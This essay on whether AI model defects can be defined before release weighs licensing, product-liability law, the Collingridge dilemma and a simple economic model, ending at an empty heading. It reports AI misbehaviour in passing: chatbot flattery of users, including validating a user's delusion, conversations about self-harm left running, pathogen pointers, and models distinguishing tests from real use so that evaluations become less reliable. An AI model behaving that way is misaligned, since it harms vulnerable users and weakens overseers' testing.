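# Can defects in frontier AI models be defined before the models are used?

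## The argument and the terms it uses

Developers build general-purpose AI models without a single task in mind, and other people adapt them to many. The same model may draft contracts, write software, tutor a child and answer questions about medicines. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some AI companies have proposed that a public authority should approve frontier models before release, meaning before the developer makes them available outside the company. This arrangement is called premarket licensing, and American law already applies it to vaccines and nuclear power plants.

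Critics object to licensing on several grounds, such as its cost to small competitors. One objection would stand even if the process were cheap and fair. The authority would have to turn away defective models, and nobody can say what counts as a defect in such a model until people have used it. (A defect, in this debate, is a property of a product that makes it less safe than the law or a standard requires.) Written out as premises, the argument runs:

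1. An authority that grants or refuses licences needs a standard to decide by.
2. A standard needs a definition of what is unacceptable.
3. For a general-purpose model, that definition comes only from use.
4. Licensing before release is therefore premature.

The argument is related to two older ideas. One is the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects. The other is Friedrich Hayek's claim that no central authority can gather the knowledge spread among many people.

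Supporters of strict oversight accept the first two premises, as critics do. A former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters, wrote in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) that there can be no "AI sheriff" until somebody has decided what appropriate behaviour is. He opposed licensing mainly because it enriches established companies and because anyone can download and alter freely available models, but he still wanted standards and a new agency to enforce them.

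Both premises are a little weaker than they look. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a Stanford essay by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues on the tools of AI regulation, notes that American agencies grant some export licences based on the facts of each transaction. An authority can evidently license without a complete list of faults. A licence can also depend on the company's conduct, such as its security against theft, without specifying the model's possible faults. A critic can answer that developers can't predict decisions when an agency has discretion without criteria, and that a careful company may still release a dangerous model. Those answers have some force, so the argument depends mostly on the third premise.

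### Three readings of the third premise

On the conceptual reading, what counts as a defect depends on how a model is used. For example, a crime novelist and a stalker both want a chatbot that writes convincing threatening letters. Inspecting the model cannot show whether this skill is a defect, because that depends on what people do with it and what everyone else decides to tolerate. This is plausible for some properties of models, but the argument requires it to be true of all of them, so a single property that people can condemn in advance would refute it. One candidate is the potential for catastrophic misuse. Guha and colleagues report that in September 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, committed not to deploy models with that potential.

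If the conceptual reading were correct, it would support the strongest policy, never granting a licence, because no one could define a new model's defects before it was used. But this also assumes that people learn nothing from one model that applies to the next. If they learned from last year's model what they will not tolerate, they can write that into this year's standard.

The evidential reading is more modest. It holds that the defect is already in the model at release, but only use reveals it. For this to be true, tests before release must miss serious defects that ordinary use then uncovers. Altman (2023), the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, came close to this view in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*. He wrote that OpenAI could not anticipate every beneficial use, abuse or failure of its technology, and that learning from real-world use was vital for making it safer.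 But he also described more than six months of testing and improving GPT-4, then the company's most advanced model, before its release. Outside experts helped to find problems with false statements, hateful content and information about weapons during that time. By OpenAI's own account, then, testing found some defects before release, and use revealed only those that remained.

The policy that fits the evidential reading is to require no licence yet, release the model in stages, monitor it, and base rules on the problems that appear. How attractive this is depends on who is harmed when a defect is discovered. A wrong date in a school essay does little harm, but if the model helps someone to build a weapon, the defect may be discovered through the disaster that a licence was meant to prevent.

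On the practical reading, people can say what would be a defect and could in principle find it before release, but regulators cannot yet write usable tests. When Anthropic made its 2023 commitment, for example, it had named the unacceptable property but was still working with outside experts on evaluations to detect one form of it, help with biological weapons. Most of what Guha and colleagues say about standards supports this reading. They wrote that machine-learning researchers had no agreed way to quantify something like catastrophic risk, and that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into public service in 2022. They judged approval standards "exceptionally challenging", rather than impossible, to define without knowing the application.

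Facts of this kind can change over time with money and research. The policy that follows is a licence with better tests, perhaps after a trial period in a "regulatory sandbox", where companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. People easily mistake evidence for one reading for evidence for another. Showing that current tests are poor gives regulators a reason to wait for better ones or fund them, but it doesn't show that no licence could ever work.

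### What sets a licence apart

A licence is permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Licensing is among the most restrictive of the common ways to regulate a product, and it requires the most knowledge in advance.

| Tool | What it involves | Plain example | What officials must settle before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket licensing | A public authority approves the product first | A vaccine maker sends its trial data to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and waits for permission to sell | What is unacceptable |
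| Registration | The company files information with the government | A lobbyist for a foreign government reports the arrangement to the US Justice Department | Who has to register |
| Disclosure | The company informs the public or the person affected | A lender tells an applicant why it refused a loan | Which information matters |
| Audit | An examiner checks the product or company against a yardstick | An employer in New York City has its hiring software checked for bias | The yardstick, if the audit comes before release |
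| Liability | The company pays for harm it has caused | A person who falls from a broken ladder sues the maker | At most a general duty of care |
| Recall | The company takes the product back | A carmaker calls in cars whose brakes fail | Who has the power to order it |

Guha and colleagues distinguish disclosure, which gives information to the public, from registration, which gives it to the government. Registration differs from licensing in how much the government then does. A registrar mostly files the information, while a licensing authority reviews it, deliberates and may refuse. A rule's name doesn't always show which kind it is. To "register" a pesticide in the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs and benefits in detail, so the registration is in effect a licence. A rule that officials must review an audit before a model is released could also work as a licence.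 An argument against licensing therefore applies to any rule under which an official can stop a release, whatever lawmakers call it.

Legislators also have to agree on less to adopt the lighter tools. To ban facial recognition by the police, they must agree that its harms outweigh its benefits, but to make police departments disclose that they use it, they need only agree that the public should know. Registration can still require a definition, because if only models with dangerous capabilities have to register, somebody must first define those capabilities. Some proposals use a proxy, such as the amount of computation used in training, but Guha and colleagues warn that the proxy goes out of date as small models catch up with large ones.

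Lawyers call rules that apply before a product causes harm *ex ante* and rules that respond afterwards *ex post*. Liability and recall are ex post. They appeal to people who accept the third premise because, by the time a court or an agency has to identify the defect, there is usually an injured person and a record of what happened. Courts have their own tests for defects, but identifying one can still be hard after the harm.

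### The proposals of 2023

Andrew Tutt had already proposed licensing software in this way in a 2017 law review article, "An FDA for Algorithms". A Senate Judiciary subcommittee took up the idea on 16 May 2023, when it questioned Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the AI researcher Gary Marcus.

According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Marcus asked first for a safety review like the FDA's before any widespread deployment. If a company plans to introduce something to a hundred million people, he said, somebody has to look at it. He then asked for a nimble agency that would monitor products after release and have the authority to recall them. The second request makes little sense unless he expected the review to miss some problems. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI with nuclear power, where nobody can simply decide to build a plant, and wanted an agency that could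 issue and revoke licences. He also said that a buyer can sue the maker of a ladder that fails, but that there are standards for making ladders as well. Altman agreed with him on both points. Montgomery did not want a new agency. She asked for rules on particular uses of AI, with the strongest for the riskiest, but when Graham pressed her on licences, she conceded that some tools might need one.

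Altman's proposal is not entirely clear. The Washington Times (2023) quoted him as suggesting "licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities. In his written testimony, the phrase is "licensing or registration requirements", and he also calls for internal and external testing before release. The difference matters because a company can register a model that no official has judged to be safe.

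The subcommittee's leaders, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework for a bill later that year. As Guha and colleagues describe it, an independent oversight body would license companies that deploy "sophisticated general-purpose AI models" or AI for high-risk situations. To get a licence, a company would have to provide information about its models, submit to audits, and run programmes for risk management, data governance, pre-deployment testing and incident reporting. Nearly all of these conditions concern the company's conduct. None specifies which test result would keep a model off the market, and the argument about defects addresses that gap.

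Researchers at OpenAI suggested that developing frontier models might also require a licence. A dangerous model can do harm even if its developer never offers it to the public, because it can be stolen, leaked or used inside the company. "Deployment" is a broader term than "release" because it includes this internal use.

### Why a model is a harder case than a brake or a drug

A brake has a single purpose, so an engineer can say, before anyone drives the car, how quickly it must stop the car and on what kind of road. A brake that falls short is defective. Similarly, a drug comes with a named condition, a dose and a group of patients. Guha and colleagues contrast testing AI models with crash-testing cars, which works because the tests imitate the accidents that real cars have. Nobody can list the equivalent situations for a model like GPT-4 when it is created, because the developer did not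 build it for any one application. Researchers call such models "taskless". However, crash tests can imitate real accidents only because people had crashed earlier cars, and nobody concludes from this that new cars should be sold untested.

People also change models after release. They fine-tune them (train them further on material of their own), find better ways to phrase instructions, and connect them to other software. Marcus told the senators that after OpenAI released GPT-4 and then plug-ins for ChatGPT, outside developers quickly built AutoGPT, a system that could access the internet directly and write source code. An official who examined only GPT-4 would have missed what AutoGPT could do. A regulator would also have to decide how large an update by the developer must be before the model needs a new licence. The FDA, which had approved more than 500 medical devices with AI by October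 2022, has begun to explore letting one approval cover limited later changes. But those devices have narrow purposes, and Guha and colleagues doubt that the FDA's methods and timetable would suit frontier models.

Behaviour also depends on context. Blumenthal remarked at the hearing that an invented quotation might be an innocent problem in a senator's opening speech, but the same kind of mistake in an answer about drug interactions can be deeply damaging. The fault in the model is the same in both cases, and the developer often does not choose the setting. This only partly supports the third premise. OpenAI knew before it released GPT-4 that the model sometimes made things up, and had tried to reduce this. How much invention people could tolerate depended on the setting in which they used the model.

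Even a harm that looks bad in every setting has to be compared with what people could do without the model. In 2023 Emily Soice and colleagues reported an exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and explained how to generate them from synthetic DNA. Guha and colleagues replied that Wikipedia gives substantially similar pointers, so the added risk from the models was unclear. Their doubt was about the models of 2023, and extending it to more capable ones would require new evidence. Even so, a usable definition of this defect would include a description of the dangerous answer and some measure of how much more it helps a person than a library would.

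It can also be unclear whose defect it is, because so many people shape the final product. New York City's law on hiring software makes the employer responsible for the audit, even when another firm built the tool. Some critics would put the burden on the vendor, who is better placed to prevent discrimination. When a general-purpose model fails, the cause may be the developer's training, a second company's changes, or the task a user gave it.

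## How product law decides that something is defective

Courts and safety agencies have had to define defects for decades, often in products that people used in ways engineers hadn't planned. If the conceptual reading is right that use determines what a defect is, their definitions should depend on what happened after people began to use the product, and one American test comes close to working this way.

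### Broken wheels

In the US, carmakers certify their own cars against federal standards and don't need government approval before selling a model. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall later. Under the statute, a defect "includes any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material" of a vehicle or its equipment. This definition is circular, so judges have had to decide what counts as a defect.

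The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, defined a defective part in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), which lawyers call "Wheels". General Motors had fitted about 200,000 pickup trucks with some 810,000 wheels of one type, and some of the wheels broke. The company blamed owners who overloaded their trucks, often with living quarters called campers mounted on the truck bed. The government replied that the cause did not matter if enough wheels had failed. The judges rejected both positions. They held that a part is defective if it suffers "a significant number of failures" in normal use, not counting failures from ordinary age and wear. Normal use includes abuse that the maker can reasonably foresee, such as moderate overloading or poor maintenance.

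A "significant" number of failures means little more than a number that is not trivial. The government had sworn statements from 160 owners who reported 436 failures, or about one wheel in 1,900, and General Motors never denied that a significant number had failed. For a part that should last as long as the truck, the government does not have to explain why it broke. Once the government has shown enough failures, the court presumes a defect, and the maker has to prove that gross and unforeseeable abuse was the cause. The judges added that Congress cared about daily performance in "the myriad conditions of use experienced by the public" rather than results from the maker's proving grounds.

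The strongest legal support for the argument against licensing is that a record of failures on the road can prove a defect by itself, even if nobody has found a fault in the design or the metal. But the same statute also lets officials establish a defect through testing, inspection or research.

### Defects without failures

NHTSA's (2016) guidance on automated safety technologies, which range from emergency braking to self-driving systems, describes another way to decide that a product is defective. The agency needs the performance record only when it doesn't know the engineering cause of a failure. When it knows the cause, it wrote, a software defect exists "regardless of whether there have been any actual performance failures".

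To order a recall, NHTSA must also show that the defect poses an unreasonable risk, which requires forecasting harm. For a hazard as serious as an engine fire, it relies on a 1977 ruling about carburettors, in which the judges considered even an "exceedingly small" number of future injuries unreasonably large.

One of NHTSA's examples is an electronic gear lever that gives the driver no feel for which gear is engaged. A driver may get out thinking the car is in park when it isn't. If the car neither warns the driver effectively nor stops itself from moving, the agency may treat the design as an unreasonable risk. An engineer could find this problem before anyone bought the car, because people already know how drivers behave.

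NHTSA's guidance is not binding, and its rule for software depends on a known cause. Developers can seldom trace a language model's bad answer to one part of the network the way a programmer might trace a stalled engine to a line of code. Sometimes they can identify a rough cause. OpenAI, for example, attributed the excessive flattery of a 2025 GPT-4o update partly to training on users' ratings. It is unclear whether that would be enough under NHTSA's rule.

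### A safer design at the time of sale

People who sue over an injury usually face a different test, and one injured person is enough to bring a case. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, set out an influential version of the test in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which state courts may adopt or ignore. Under section 2, the product must have been defective when it was sold or distributed. A design is defective if the seller could have reduced the foreseeable risks by using a reasonable alternative design, and if failing to use it made the product not reasonably safe.

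Suppose a man believes his neighbours are spying on him. A chatbot tells him he is right and spends several weeks helping him plan how to catch them. He stops sleeping and ends up in hospital. Would the chatbot be defective under either of the two tests?

Under the "Wheels" rule, his case alone would prove little. An agency would collect similar cases, compare the rate with that of other chatbots, and ask whether these users were doing anything unusual. The company might point to terms of service that tell people not to rely on the chatbot for medical help. General Motors made a similar argument about its owner's manual, but the argument failed because the company knew that people overload trucks. Talking to a chatbot all night is probably closer to moderate overloading than to gross abuse.

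It would be harder to show that the chatbot had failed at all. Anyone can see that a wheel is broken, but the man might have become deluded without the chatbot. The D.C. Circuit faced a similar difficulty in *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), where the government claimed that cars skidded because their rear brakes locked too early. Skids, like delusions, can have many causes. The judges contrasted the government's circumstantial evidence with the broken wheels of the earlier case, which they called "tell-tale, eloquent manifestations of a defect", and the government lost.

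Under section 2, the man's lawyers would not need other cases, but they would have to prove that the chatbot caused his injury, that the developer could have foreseen the chatbot's behaviour, and that the developer had a reasonable alternative. That alternative might be training against flattery or a check that interrupts such conversations. Pre-release test results would be useful evidence on the last two points. The developer could answer that a model that doubts its users is worse for everyone else, including people whose neighbours really are spying on them.

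If nobody could have foreseen the behaviour in the first chatbot of this kind, its design was not defective under section 2, however many people it harmed. The next developer would be able to foresee the behaviour, so its chatbot could be defective on the day of release.

### What the chatbot lawsuits call the defect

Lawyers have already had to specify defects in chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with its characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* she blamed design choices, such as making the characters seem human and not checking users' ages. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app itself rather than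 from ideas or expressions within it. At that stage judges assume the alleged facts are true, so she did not decide whether the app was defective. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle.

The parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide made a similar claim about ChatGPT in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025. They alleged that GPT-4o's memory, humanlike sympathy and tendency to agree had kept their son talking, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm without ending the conversations. The safer design they proposed would stop such conversations automatically. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025 and blamed, among other things, misuse and unforeseeable use, much as General Motors had. By the end of 2025, no court had ruled on whether GPT-4o was defective.

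Both families traced the defect to a company's decisions and used the conversations as proof. Their lawyers knew what had gone wrong when they wrote the complaints. Without that knowledge, a reviewer could still have noticed before release that an app did not check ages, but might not have identified the model's memory or sympathy as dangerous, since many users like these features.

### The European directive

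The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes software a product for strict liability. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the new rules. This could affect chatbots already in use.

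A product is defective under Article 7 if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. The second part allows legislators to define some defects in advance. If a claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes a defect. For the first part, judges consider all the circumstances. These include:

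- how people can reasonably be expected to use the product
- the needs of the users it is meant for
- the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it
- the effect of any ability to keep learning after release

A product is not defective merely because a better one appears later. The man with the suspicious neighbours could claim for medically recognised damage to his psychological health. If technical complexity made it excessively difficult to prove a defect, he would need to show only that one was likely. The court would then presume a defect, and the company could try to rebut that presumption.

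The directive also changes the moment at which courts judge the product. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist at release. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control, and being able to supply updates counts as control. A chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers may remain under the developer's control as long as anyone uses it. Such a product can become defective after release, for example when the developer issues a bad update or the system learns something dangerous from its users.

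Another defence applies if the manufacturer proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either at release or while the product was under its control. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes the test as specific to the product and the defect, so arguing that AI in general is poorly understood would probably not be enough. Once researchers know how to detect a defect, a developer that still controls the model can no longer use this defence for it.

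Critics of licensing worry about this situation, which European legislators treated as one where the defect exists but nobody can discover it. Governments differ on who should bear the loss. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, so manufacturers there pay even for such defects. Hungary limits the defence for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering.

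Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many are late. By Reed Smith's count in August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Eversheds Sutherland's November article lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished, but Reed Smith gives the date and number of Lithuania's act. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany followed on 27 October, bringing the total to at least four. Britain is not bound by the directive, but Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that its Law Commission opened a consultation on 8 October on a similar proposal to treat AI systems as products under strict liability.

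### Lawsuits as a source of information

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) that lawsuits can help produce the knowledge regulators lack. Litigation reveals what went wrong and who could have prevented it, and regulators can use those findings to write rules that apply before the next product causes harm. She models this feedback loop between liability and regulation on medical products, which are subject to both FDA regulation and product liability. Her argument only partly supports critics of licensing, because she gives a reason to let courts work on the problem early but also assumes that useful advance rules can follow.

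Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, sees much less need for such rules. He argues that judges can already deal with AI by adapting general principles of law case by case, and that early regulation may lock in early designs. He thinks new rules should be rare, modest and general.

How much anyone learns from a lawsuit depends partly on what the parties must disclose. Under Germany's new act, a court can order a developer to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, and can order third parties such as suppliers to do the same. An independent expert can examine source code or training data while the court protects trade secrets. If the defendant refuses to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product is defective. But a settlement can end a case before the evidence becomes public, and the settlement in *Garcia* left the central question about Character.AI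 undecided.

Lawsuits are also slow. General Motors introduced its wheel in 1959 and dropped it after the 1965 model year. The regulator, acting under a 1966 law, began to investigate when the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader reported an accident in September 1968. In 1975 the appeals court sent the case back for further proceedings. Developers replace frontier models much faster than that, so a court may well reach its findings about a model after its users have switched to another. Those findings could still help regulators write a standard for later models, if the old fault is relevant to them.

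### Does use make the defect?

"Wheels" offers further support for the conceptual reading. General Motors said that campers became much larger and more common in the mid-1960s, and that it could not have anticipated this when it introduced the wheel. If so, the same wheel may have been strong enough for the customers of 1960 and too weak for those of 1965. The D.C. Circuit also noted that a part might be defective in police cars but not in family cars, because the police drive differently. Nobody could identify such a defect from the part alone.

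However, the test depends on expected use. Judges work out what use to expect from experience with comparable vehicles and from what the maker told its customers. Chevrolet's 1965 brochure, for example, showed one of these trucks carrying a camper. A wheel that cannot bear the expected load is defective before it breaks. The federal trial court in Washington also assumed that the defect comes before the failure when it restated the rule in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), referring to vehicles that had failed "in consequence of the defect". NHTSA can find a defect without any failures, and European manufacturers can plead that a defect was undiscoverable. Neither would be possible if use were what made a product defective.

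Product law therefore treats use mainly as evidence of a defect, and the conceptual reading is wrong about foreseeable harms. It is more plausible for a use that nobody expected, but even then the defect is not defined afterwards to fit the use. Under section 2, the design was not defective. Under the directive, it may have been defective all along, but the manufacturer may have a defence. The clearest exception is a product that learns from its users, because they can give it a fault that it did not have at release.

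The evidential reading is much easier to defend. If the government was right about the wheel, the weakness existed in 1959, but the investigation that found it began nine years later, after an injury.

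## The Collingridge dilemma and models of learning from use

General Motors could easily have changed its truck wheel before selling it, but nobody had a reason to demand a change until the wheels were on the road. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that new technologies often follow this pattern.

Collingridge wrote that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change the technology. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the passage that later writers usually cite. While a technology is still easy to control, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. Once people can see the consequences, control "has become costly and slow".

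Collingridge's own example was the car. According to *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996), people in 1908 could still have changed the design and use of cars with little trouble, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Today anyone can measure those effects, but changing the car is hard. *From Ethics to Law* (Chesterman, 2023) adds that a British Royal Commission studied the dangers of motor cars in 1906 and worried most about the dust they threw up. Transport now produces about a quarter of all energy-related carbon dioxide emissions. The commission examined cars before most people used them, roughly as a licensing authority would, and missed harms much larger than the one it found.

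Early study misses so much partly because a young technology keeps changing. Its effects appear only after companies have put it into products and people have built it into their economic and social lives, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an essay in the *UCLA Law Review*. By then other technologies depend on it, so changing it means changing them too, a problem Collingridge called entrenchment. For example, cars are harder to change or restrict once petrol stations, suburbs and supermarkets with large car parks have been built around them.

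### The half that the argument against licensing leaves out

Critics of licensing use only the first half of the dilemma when they tell an authority to wait for evidence from use. The second half is that a technology is hard to control by the time its harms are known. To conclude that waiting is wise, anyone who accepts both halves must also assume that AI models will still be easy to control at that point.

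That is plausible for some models. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change it for every user at once, which no carmaker could do in 1908. It is much less plausible when anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. The developer can stop offering the model but can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded. Even a hosted model becomes harder to withdraw as other companies build products on it.

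The critics can also use the second half of the dilemma, because rules become entrenched too. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research organisation that opposes early AI rules, cites Adam Thierer's work on telecommunications in the 1980s and 1990s, when rigid mandates delayed digital networks and mobile phones. An agency that licensed AI models would have its own staff and procedures, and large companies would have adapted to it, so Congress might find it no easier to remove than a bad model. The dilemma therefore gives reasons for caution about both regulating early and waiting, but it doesn't show which mistake would be harder to undo.

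### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge thought that better prediction would not solve the problem, so he worked on the second half of the dilemma. He adopted the philosopher Karl Popper's view that error is unavoidable and that people make progress by finding their mistakes. He advised choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct, a property he called corrigibility. A decision is corrigible if people can find and fix its mistakes quickly and at low cost, and if those mistakes do little damage in the meantime.

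He also wrote that a technology is hard to correct when it takes a long time to build, comes in large units, ties up a lot of capital and needs special infrastructure. He found these features in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. When nobody knows in advance what it would cost to correct a mistake, he preferred the option with low fixed costs, because there is less to lose by abandoning it. He wanted people to keep several technical options available and to monitor a technology for as long as they used it.

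This remedy gives some support to both sides of the licensing debate. It favours releasing a hosted chatbot to a few thousand people, watching what happens and keeping the means to withdraw it. It counts against publishing the weights of a model that might help somebody make a weapon, because the mistake could be terrible and permanent. Collingridge wrote that society ought to avoid decisions that it cannot take in small steps. To enforce that advice, officials would need the power to stop some releases, which amounts to licensing. They would have to ask whether the company could take the release back and how much damage a mistake might do first. Answering those questions is easier than identifying every defect in the model, although the second still requires some prediction.

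Croy's main objection is that people who can't foresee a technology's effects can't judge how much to spend on keeping it corrigible. A developer can't spend its whole budget on detecting and correcting errors, and the money is wasted if the errors turn out to be rare or trivial. In 1908, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because people had neither the foresight nor the instruments. Croy also argues that if people really knew nothing about a technology's future, they would have no reason to prefer the corrigible path and might as well choose at random.

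Collingridge's answer was that people can judge how flexible a system is by examining the system itself, without knowing how the world will affect it. This is about half right for AI models. Whether a company can withdraw a model depends mostly on how it distributed the model, which an official can check on the day of release. But how much convenience or profit to give up for that ability depends on the expected harm, which an official can't learn by inspecting the distribution system.

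### Is every model a new technology?

Croy also asked when a technology counts as new. The electric car of 1990 was new in a sense, but eighty years of living with cars let people forecast its consequences far better than anyone could forecast those of the car in 1908. He thought most technologies lie somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late.

Genus and Stirling find a similar idea in Collingridge's work. People may be able to avoid big mistakes by drawing on what they know about similar decisions, even when they don't yet know how a particular technology will work in practice. This applies to frontier models because many faults, such as invented facts, recur from one model to the next. Past experience is less useful when a model can do something that no earlier model could.

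In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) identify three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power. Collingridge assumes that a technology has an early and a late stage, though he is vague about where one ends and the other begins. He treats the relevant knowledge as factual prediction of consequences. He also assumes that people outside the research, such as politicians, will control the technology. Liebert and Schmidt reply that much modern science pursues practical purposes from the start, so the public can debate those purposes while researchers are still setting their agenda, before there are any consequences to predict.

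Liebert and Schmidt's reply works best where a technology has a specific purpose. If a company trains a model to break into computer networks, officials can judge the project without a detailed forecast. The reply works less well for a general-purpose model, whose developer can honestly say that it is meant to be useful for almost everything. Liebert and Schmidt also object to Collingridge's remedy because people who took his criteria seriously might stop developing new technologies altogether. That result would conflict with the aims of critics of licensing who cite him.

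Other writers doubt that people should be looking for a solution to the dilemma. Nordmann, in *A forensics of wishing*, objects that people who try to solve it have begun to treat the future as something to design. Genus and Stirling's concerns are more political. Collingridge wanted the groups that a technology affects to share power over it, each with a veto, but he never explained how to identify them in advance or how to give weaker groups real influence. His preference for small steps is also poorly suited to problems that need fast and large changes, such as climate change. A regulator that released AI models in stages would still have to decide whose complaints count as evidence of a defect.

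### The evidence dilemma

Advisers to governments now use a version of Collingridge's problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which researchers prepared after the first AI Safety Summit, called it the "evidence dilemma". AI can advance suddenly, so policymakers often have to weigh its benefits and risks without much scientific evidence. If they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared for harm or no longer able to prevent it.

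A year later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, described a more specific drawback of acting early, which is that it can entrench measures that don't work. They also reported that testing before release had become less reliable, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. They recommended no particular policy.

The evidence dilemma differs from Collingridge's in two ways. Collingridge was writing about whole technologies over decades, while the evidence dilemma can arise between one model and the next. Policymakers who face the evidence dilemma can also gather evidence, rather than only act or wait. The 2025 report suggested that early warning systems, and rules requiring developers to show evidence of safety before release, could make the dilemma less severe. Under such rules, a government no longer has to prove the harm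 itself.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that gathering evidence should be the first aim of regulation, and list 15 regulatory goals that would help people identify and study AI risks. They warn that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks, and that the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry around 1985 used calls for more evidence to delay rules. Today's critics may still be sincere, and a demand for evidence can be sensible whoever makes it. But a critic who says that only use can reveal defects has good reason to support rules that make companies record and report the defects found in use.

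### A two-period example

Economists have tried to work out how long a government should wait, and for what, using models in which society gradually learns whether a technology is harmful. A two-period example shows most of what matters in these models.

Suppose an AI model is defective with probability 0.1. Each period of use brings society a benefit of 10, whether or not the model is defective, but a defective model also does harm H each period. One period of use reveals for certain whether the model is defective. If it is, the company then withdraws it. For simplicity, a benefit next period counts as much as one today.

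If the company releases the model now, society can expect 10 − 0.1H in the first period. In the second, the model is still in use only if it is sound, which gives 0.9 × 10 = 9. The total is 19 − 0.1H. If the company instead spends the first period on a perfect test, society gets nothing in that period and can expect 9 in the second. Releasing now is better if H is below 100, and testing first is better if it is above.

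If H = 150, release yields 4 and testing yields 9, so testing is better. If no test exists and the only alternative is never to release the model, which yields 0, then release is better, even though it has an expected loss of 5 in the first period. Society accepts that loss to find out whether the model is sound, and the knowledge is worth 9 in the second period. On these assumptions, the argument for learning from use is correct.

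The value of release depends heavily on whether a defective model can be withdrawn. Suppose withdrawal fails half the time, perhaps because people have copied the model. The probability that the model is defective and remains in use for the second period is then 0.05, and the net loss in that case is 140. This lowers the value of release by 7, from 4 to −3, so never releasing the model becomes the better choice. The two options break even when withdrawal fails two times in seven.

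| Policy | H = 50 | H = 150 | H = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, withdrawal always works | 14 | 4 | −6 |
| Release now, withdrawal fails half the time | 12 | −3 | −18 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Wait for a test that catches half of defective models | 7 | 2 | −3 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row assumes that the imperfect test never rejects a sound model and that the company releases whatever passes. With H = 150, the test is worth waiting for only if it catches at least about 64% of defective models. Waiting for a worse test forgoes a period of benefits and still lets too many defective models through. How well tests of frontier models actually work is therefore an important empirical question. Tests can also reject sound models, and even one that catches every defective model isn't worth waiting for if it rejects more than five in nine sound ones.

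Releasing the model and learning from its use makes sense if the harm is 50, even when withdrawal is unreliable, but if the harm is 250, releasing it without a good test is never worthwhile. This is one reason a single answer for "AI" is unlikely to be right, since the same model may have a small defect that users should discover and a possible large one that somebody should test for before release.

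### Releasing to a few people first

Staged release seems to allow both kinds of learning. If the company offers the model to a tenth of its users in the first period, the expected loss falls from 5 to 0.5. If the trial is still certain to reveal the defect, the total is 8.5, nearly as good as with a perfect test.

However, a small trial may reveal much less. Suppose the chance of discovering the defect equals the share of users in the trial, so a trial with a tenth of users has a one-in-ten chance of discovering it. If nothing goes wrong in that trial, releasing the model to everyone would still have an expected loss, so society has lost 0.5 on the trial and learned too little to act on. With these numbers, a trial is worthwhile only if it includes more than five-ninths of all users, and full release is the best option.

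Staged release works well for finding faults that appear in most conversations and badly for finding those that appear once in a million. Tests are also likely to miss rare faults, which is part of the case for the evidential reading. But a company can choose whom to include in a staged release, and a trial with security researchers may reveal more about hacking than one with ten times as many ordinary users.

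### Does knowledge come from time or from use?

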